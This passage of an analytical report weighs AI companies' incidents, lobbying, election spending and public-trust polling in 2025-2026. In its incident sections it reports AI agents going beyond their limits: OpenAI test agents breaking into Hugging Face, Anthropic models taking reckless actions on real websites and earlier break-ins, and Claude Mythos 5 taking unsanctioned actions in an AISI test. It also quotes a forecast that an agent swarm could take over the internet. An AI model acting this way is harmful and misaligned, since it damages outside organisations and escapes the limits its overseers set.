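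xAI's explanation in July was fairly good. Within four days of Grok's posts, it apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior" and published the instructions it held responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It removed those instructions and said it had rebuilt the system. But it launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts and did not publish a system card for it until August. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission.

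The second scandal was worse because real people were the targets. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and it has long opposed X, which once sued it. Even if the true total were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have produced about 300,000 such images.

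xAI could hardly have been surprised. In August 2025 it had released an image generator with a "spicy" setting, which a reporter found would produce nude pictures of Taylor Swift. Consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate that month.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, but the people who could still make them were paying for the service. About five days later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Elon Musk said that Grok refuses illegal requests, that the company fixes the flaw when someone tricks it, and that users who make illegal content should face the consequences. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. This does not answer most of the complaints, which were about images of women and girls in underwear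 or swimwear. The company that builds and runs the tool can also stop such images much more easily than the people in them can.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after xAI gave assurances. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations. The blocks and the order show that governments thought the danger was urgent. Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and none of these early steps established what xAI's managers knew.

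### Chatbots and young people at risk

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. He had talked to ChatGPT for months about his state of mind, and his parents found the conversations after he died. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing to release the model ahead of Google.

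They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If that is true, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no procedure that made anyone act on it, much as nobody stopped the test after the 27 June alert in the Hugging Face case. However, an automatic flag doesn't show that any employee knew about him.

OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had a history of suicidal thoughts before he started using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for anyone under 18. That argument is weak, because OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and did not check their ages effectively. The point about his history is more serious, because it is very hard to know what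 would have happened without the chatbot. The full conversations would help a court decide between the two accounts.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. These changes were sensible, and it seems OpenAI could have made them before the lawsuit.

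In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe sexual acts to children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, the answers it described were acceptable rather than ideal. Neither point is much of a defence, because several departments had approved an explicit rule about children. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or romance, and admitted that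 its earlier approach had been a mistake.

### Recklessness, error and dispute

| Case | Warning | When those affected learned of it | Company's account | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 2026 | Signs in May, June and early July | Hugging Face found the break-in itself; OpenAI admitted its role about ten days after it began | Detailed by August, but wrong at first about the motive | Paused some training; made monitoring compulsory |
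| Anthropic: websites, 2026 | Earlier signs of reckless behaviour in its models | Philadelphia police after 81 days | Voluntary, with most organisations unnamed | Cut live web access for internal evaluations |
| xAI: antisemitic posts, 2025 | A similar failure in May | At once, in public | Specific, within four days | Removed the instructions |
| xAI: sexualised images, 2026 | Complaints from August 2025 | Many saw the images on X | Mostly blamed users | Limits in stages, under pressure |
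| OpenAI: Raine case, 2025 | 377 flagged messages, according to his parents | His parents found the chats after his death | Denied responsibility; admitted weaker safeguards in long chats | Parental controls |
| Meta: chatbot rules, 2025 | Its staff had approved the text | Parents could read about it in the press | Called the rules an error | Removed them; retrained its chatbots |

The sexualised images are the clearest case of recklessness. xAI had seen how people used its image tools, the victims had not agreed to any risk, and the company kept the feature available to paying users after the harm was obvious. Meta's rules are the next clearest case. The evidence is a document rather than an allegation, and several people must have read the words about children before approving them. Whether senior executives knew has still to be shown, but an organisation can be reckless without their knowledge.

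Anthropic's website incidents appear to have been mistakes. The harm was small, no one has produced evidence that staff expected it, and the company reported cases that outsiders might never have discovered. Its earlier break-ins were more serious, and it went months without noticing them, which is a poor record for a company that markets itself on safety. Grok's antisemitic posts probably began as a mistake too, but the failure in May had already made that excuse less convincing.

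The Hugging Face case is still in dispute. If OpenAI's account is right, the people who restarted the tests in July did not have the same information as those who saw the signs in May. That would be bad organisation rather than knowingly taking a risk. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to excuse, but much depends on what the staff on call understood at the time. Their messages from that day would be better evidence than any later report. In the Raine case, the two sides disagree about what caused the death and what OpenAI should have foreseen.

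### Why candid companies look worse

The number of incidents the public knows about depends on how many happen, how many the company detects, and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another has 30, detects three and publishes one. The public would probably trust the second developer more because it disclosed fewer incidents, even though it had three times as many.

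Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its records, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to announce. According to Axios, Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A developer that has published no incidents has therefore most likely either not looked for them or not disclosed them.

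Sometimes the account of an incident comes from outside the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. The institute was candid about its own methods as well as about Anthropic's model, and has since changed that practice.

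Disclosing an incident is better evidence of openness when the company could have kept it secret. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI came forward, so it would have been extremely risky for OpenAI to hide its role. Nobody in Philadelphia had noticed the false tip, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it. Anthropic's report is therefore better evidence of openness than OpenAI's first statement, even though it came much later. OpenAI acted more voluntarily when it let METR read more than a thousand of its agents' records.

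Critics can make the problem worse by punishing companies that disclose incidents while ignoring those that stay silent. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. But excusing every company that confesses would also be a mistake, because a confession doesn't undo the harm or show that the company took reasonable care beforehand.

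METR wants every company to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If all developers had to search for the same kinds of incident and publish the results, a low count would be some evidence that a developer had few incidents. Until then, readers can learn more from who discovered an incident, and whether later evidence contradicted the company's first account, than from the number reported.

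## Lobbying and public warnings

Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 as one of two reasons for AI companies to slow down. Companies that warn the public about their own products also lobby the people who would regulate them, and the lobbying often leaves a record in letters about bills, disclosure forms and campaign finance filings. If a company's warnings are sincere, its requests to lawmakers should roughly match them.

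### Positions on AI bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

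Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. The former OpenAI researchers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo later accused him of calling for regulation and then opposing it when a state bill proposed it. That was slightly unfair, because he had asked for a federal law. His later statements are harder to reconcile. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), he and Amodei were both saying that the most advanced models need regulation and independent testing before release. Independent testing isn't the same as a government licence, and Altman may have changed his mind twice for good reasons. But a senator who relied on his 2023 testimony would have misjudged his position in 2025.

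Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop SB 1047's plan for a new regulator and the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

The next dispute was over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

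| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Opposed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for federal pre-emption |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it; wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | A co-founder criticised the draft; the company welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version |

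Federal disclosure forms show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose faster, from $720,000 to just over $3 million. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024. The forms list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so the letters are better evidence of its aims.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

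While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. Several had criticised its plan to restructure. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critic, said OpenAI had demanded records of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

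Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Both groups said they had taken no money from him.

OpenAI's explanation accounts for some of its demands, since a defendant may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying for apparently independent support, and subpoenas are routine in large lawsuits. It doesn't account for the questions about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims, or for the breadth of the demands on the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief. A small group has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, so the demands could discourage criticism even if OpenAI didn't intend them to. Joshua Achiam, who later testified to Altman's honesty, wrote at the time that "this doesn't seem great".

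### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
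|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million |
| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

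Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, not the company's. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for state elections. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The Center campaigns against unlimited political spending, but its total doesn't conflict with the $79 million, since groups can save money, spend it on state races or run advertisements about issues instead of candidates.

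Anthropic spent its money less directly. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February and another $20 million in July. A spokesperson said the July gift "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction does less than it seems to, because Public First Action also supports two political committees that back candidates, and if Anthropic pays for the group's lobbying, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. However, Anthropic announced the gifts itself, so voters could at least find out about them.

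The New York race shows the largest gap between a company's stated position and its president's political spending. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, and OpenAI welcomed its final version in December 2025. Six months later, a network that Brockman had helped to fund was spending millions to keep Bores out of Congress. Outsiders will struggle to treat a company's president as a private citizen when he pays to influence the laws that govern it, even though OpenAI can fairly say that the donations were Brockman's own. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters wanted light regulation.

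Some of the advertising also hid what the argument was about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither told voters what the donors wanted from the candidate, though both statements may have been true, and groups with a single interest often support both parties.

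The spending went badly. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this can produce an impressive win rate without changing who sits in Congress. Its largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline."

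OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had promised a total of $50 million to an AI super PAC, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September, he told staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees, who seem to have had more influence over Brockman's politics than safety staff usually have over a release.

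### The September proposals

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

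He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult; competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.

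Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the common description of his plan as a pause slightly overstates it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models might behave.

That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause, and global markets dipped the following Monday. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also discussing a joint body to set safety standards, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that Olson expected to raise $100 billion.

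### The suspicion of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, later used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how a ban can have sincere supporters and also enrich others. Baptists wanted Sunday alcohol sales banned for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day.

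Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said of AI companies (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

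A slowdown could also protect the leading developers from competition. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that if those developers arrange it themselves, it could preserve their lead. It might also remove cheaper competitors. Most of the best downloadable models come from Chinese start-ups, and Olson notes that a serious attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on using them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would lose little from such restrictions and might gain customers. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits this suspicion well.

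Critics also think the warnings help sell shares, since a product powerful enough to endanger humanity sounds valuable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (in the article carried by ABC News) that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

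Anthropic responds that it has called for regulation for several years, including when doing so had no obvious benefit for the company. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. The accounts of former employees also support the view that the warnings are sincere. Coxon said executives sound more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their fear were a sales pitch.

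The people who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Sacks and Gurley are venture capitalists, and a slower industry or stricter rules could hurt the start-ups that investors like them fund. Jensen Huang, who has promoted open models, sells the chips that people train and run them on. Neither these interests nor Amodei's shares refute the arguments that each side makes.

### What each explanation predicts

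If the companies mainly want to protect their position, they should favour rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, and put off expensive precautions until someone forces them to act. If they are mainly afraid, they should sometimes accept rules that hurt them most, and sometimes take precautions before anyone forces them to.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 could reflect either sincere concern about safety or commercial self-interest. The company said the law would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would take it less work than it would take less careful rivals. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company trying to keep start-ups out would probably not choose a law that exempts them from those duties. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI regulation is slightly better evidence of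 sincerity, because the ban would have freed the company from such regulation.

Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 gives some reason to doubt that it believes its own warnings of catastrophe. The bill would have let the state sue Anthropic before a disaster, and Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove that power. It may sincerely have thought the provision was badly designed. But we might expect a company that foresees a catastrophe to want enforcement beforehand, since a lawsuit afterwards may come too late.

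Stigler's theory of regulatory capture doesn't fit OpenAI's record well, because for most of 2024 and 2025 the company resisted rules or tried to replace them with lighter federal ones. A simpler explanation is that, like most companies, it wanted to avoid the cost and delay of regulation. That isn't dishonest in itself, although it is somewhat at odds with Altman's warnings.

The September endorsements are weaker evidence of sincere concern than they appear. A company that was afraid but could not slow down alone would want everyone to slow down together, and so would a company protecting its lead. The participation of OpenAI and SpaceX is some evidence of sincerity, because a freeze that favoured Anthropic would have hurt them. But all four companies were ahead of most competitors, so they could still have gained as a group.

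Unilateral actions are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in November it delayed training its next model. OpenAI's pause also came before any law required it, but only after its agents had attacked another company. These steps make it hard to argue that the warnings are only talk, although they were fairly cheap for companies of this size.

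Karpf (2026) complains in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the IPO would not have made any model safer, which weakens the complaint, but new shareholders expect growth, so a company that wanted to be free to slow down had a reason to wait. A clearer test would be whether a company supports a rule that restricts it more than anyone else, such as a limit on computing power that binds only the largest developer. If the leading company campaigned for such a limit, it would be hard to explain as regulatory capture.

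### Why a true warning can fail to persuade

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and believes the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings also attract investors and favourable laws. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 22%. If warnings harmed the company enough that it would issue one just 10% of the time without a real danger, the warning should raise the estimate to 69%.

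The reader in the first case has good reason to be unmoved by the warning, even if the danger is real and the company is telling the truth. But the warning is no reason to lower their estimate below 20%. Some critics wrongly treat the companies' motives as proof that the danger is invented. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Even if Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, that is not evidence that its models are safe.

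A company can make its warning more persuasive by giving something up for it, or by pointing to evidence that does not depend on its word. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of this kind because the victim reported it before OpenAI did. The essay's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months is much harder to check, and readers who distrust Amodei have little besides his word to judge it by.

### What distrust did to the proposal

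The agreement among the four companies did not lead to quick action. Olson reports that critics soon made clear how much they distrusted the leading developers and the people who might check them. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of their models, or take money from funders worried about extinction. The objections to METR's ties with Anthropic therefore threatened the first step of Amodei's plan, which the other two steps relied on for verification. Some people with connections in Washington told Axios they were considering starting their own evaluation companies.

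Distrust was one of several obstacles. Trump opposed new rules, AI investment was supporting economic growth, and few people expected China to join a voluntary slowdown. But distrust let opponents argue their case without saying whether the danger was real.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

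He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Having AI companies police each other is an odd response to distrust of those same companies. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors work because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and neither Amodei's evaluators nor the accord's auditors have that backing.

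## Surveys of public trust in AI companies

Most of the American public shares the distrust that held back Amodei's proposal in Washington. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

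Each of these totals combines two answers. In Pew Research Center's (2026) full results, 2% had a great deal of confidence in the companies, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none. The rest were unsure or did not answer. These results would support both an AI company's claim that a third of Americans have at least some confidence in the industry and a critic's claim that only 8% have quite a bit or more.

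The overall share lacking confidence in companies, 59%, is the same as in August 2024, but only because the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Opinions of government regulation shifted the same way, and the share of Democrats lacking confidence in it rose from 54% to 74%. Donald Trump took office between the two surveys, so some of the change in trust in companies probably reflects who is president rather than how the companies behaved.

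### Trusted to do what

In May 2026, Gallup asked 3,270 adults, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Only 27% said "a lot" or "some" (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The share had risen by ten points between 2023 and 2025, to 31% (Gallup, 2025), before this fall. But "businesses" includes banks that screen loan applications with AI and shops with chatbots, so the question is a poor measure of trust in the few companies that train the models.

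For the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is more credible because a company has little to gain from publishing such a figure about its own industry. But Anthropic has long called for regulation, and the survey's finding that 71% want the government involved helps its case.

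*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents figures from the polling company Morning Consult that seem to contradict Anthropic's. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrusted each institution from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, so the companies ranked above the government in this poll but below it in Anthropic's. The polls took place months apart, and they also covered different tasks. Someone may think that OpenAI knows how to use AI safely and still not want OpenAI to decide how everyone else's AI develops.

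### Products, companies and leaders

Trust is lowest in the leaders of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, and 45% had none.

| Americans' trust in | Poll | Trusting | Distrusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Laughlin, May 2026 | 37% | 63% |
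| US companies that develop and use AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 33% | 59% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% | 74% |
| The US government as a regulator of AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 25% | 67% |

The table counts "some" trust or confidence as trusting. Its rows are only roughly comparable, because the pollsters offered different answer choices, and Quinnipiac asked about leaders after a summer of bad news about AI.

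Morning Consult's brand tracking allows a cleaner comparison because the company asks whether people trust each brand to do the right thing. In the United States, ChatGPT has a net score of +18 and OpenAI about +9. The difference may partly reflect familiarity, since 44% of Americans have no opinion of OpenAI. But people can also reasonably trust a chatbot they have found useful while doubting the company behind it.

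### Leaders most people have never heard of

The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 surveyed by CNBC and Generation Lab did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. Yet in October Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him. Even if young adults were twice as likely as Americans overall to know who he is, only 34% would know him, so at least 41% of those in the first survey would have neither known who he was nor trusted him. It is sensible not to trust an unfamiliar head of a powerful company, but those answers would not be judgments of his conduct.

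*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana et al., 2025) distinguishes distrust, which is active suspicion, from a lack of trust. Most polls don't separate the two. Morning Consult gave people a list of statements about AI companies and let them agree with as many as they liked. Only 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% chose neither statement. Quinnipiac's 74% therefore probably includes many people who have no particular suspicion of AI executives and would not have raised the subject themselves.

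Even a direct question about trust can leave unclear who is being judged and for what. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, asks about "the leaders of major AI companies", so respondents must give Elon Musk and Dario Amodei a single rating. They can call the leaders untrustworthy either for lying or for being unable to control their own models. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) separates these complaints by asking whether the creators of language models "put safety over profits" and whether they can control every version of an AI. But it then averages the answers into one score, so someone who thinks the companies are kind but incompetent scores the same as someone who thinks they are greedy but capable. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already recommended measuring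 competence, transparency and honesty separately.

### Middle answers, loaded questions and volunteers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of opinion about AI in general. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, while 34% expected more good. Without a middle answer, the positive share was almost four times as large and the negative share barely changed. A middle answer can also shrink the negative share. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did, and 39% said it does more harm. The wording affects the size of the gap, but all five surveys found more negative opinions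 than positive ones.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling group that also advises on political messages, asked a more loaded question in contested congressional districts in July 2026. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and manipulate politics, while only 22% preferred a more positive statement. In the same poll, 65% gave an unfavourable opinion of AI companies when asked a neutral question. The identical figures suggest that people who dislike the companies will accept a very harsh description of them. They do not show that 65% of voters believe every part of that description, because respondents who thought the products were addictive could not agree with that part alone.

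Survey results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser includes only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers can be very misleading. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, it found 3%. Anthropic used YouGov's panel, which people volunteer to join. Its reported margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled. If people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with technology, surveying 52,000 of them does not remove that bias.

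### Other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30 countries. Slightly fewer people on average, 48%, trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

The American figure also depends on how the question is asked. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which Stanford HAI also cites, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In the two American surveys, one run before it and one after, 62% and then 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do this. Distrust is unlikely to have fallen by 15 points and then risen by 20, so most of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions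 and the choice of answers.

Morning Consult's net trust scores for ChatGPT vary even more, from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. OpenAI has the same leaders and much the same safety record in all five countries, so its conduct can explain very little of this variation. Differences in people's hopes for the technology and in how they answer surveys are likelier explanations.

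About three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that Britons dislike tobacco and gambling companies far more.

### Opinion during the events of 2026

Some measures of trust were already falling before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Gallup's figure dropped from 31% to 27% in the year to May, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30. Morning Consult's average for ten AI brands peaked at about +12 in October 2025 and had fallen to +8.5 by April. Laughlin notes that the decline began amid headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health. But trust in Google's Gemini rose by six points over the year to April, and trust among Republicans barely moved,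 although they presumably saw many of the same headlines.

It is just as hard to link a single company's fall to a single scandal. xAI lost 5.5 points, more than any other brand, in the year when Grok made sexualised images of real people, but Perplexity, an AI search company with no scandal of that kind, lost 5.4.

Some broader measures barely changed after the break-in, the resignations and the executives' warnings that followed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, compared with 55% in March. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% held that view, almost the same as the 63% Pew found in February. These questions were about AI rather than the companies, so trust in the companies could still have changed.

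Navigator even found that opinion of AI had improved, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in the first days of October. In between, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown received heavy news coverage, and Trump signed his accord with AI companies. Perhaps the public was reassured that executives admitted the danger, or that the president had got them to sign an accord. The second explanation fits the improvement among Republicans, but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's meeting with the companies.

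September may also have been an unusual month. Among Republicans, 55% had a favourable opinion of AI in December 2025, 47% in September and 54% in October, so the October figure was mostly a return to normal. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could explain the four-point rise in favourable opinion among all Americans, though probably not the whole six-point fall in unfavourable opinion.

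Timing cannot show which of these explanations is right, because everyone lived through the same month and there is no comparable group of Americans that the news did not reach. Comparing people who followed the story with people who did not would help only a little, because the two groups differ in other ways. Surveying the same people before and after an event would be better, because it would show whether those who heard about it changed their minds more than the others.

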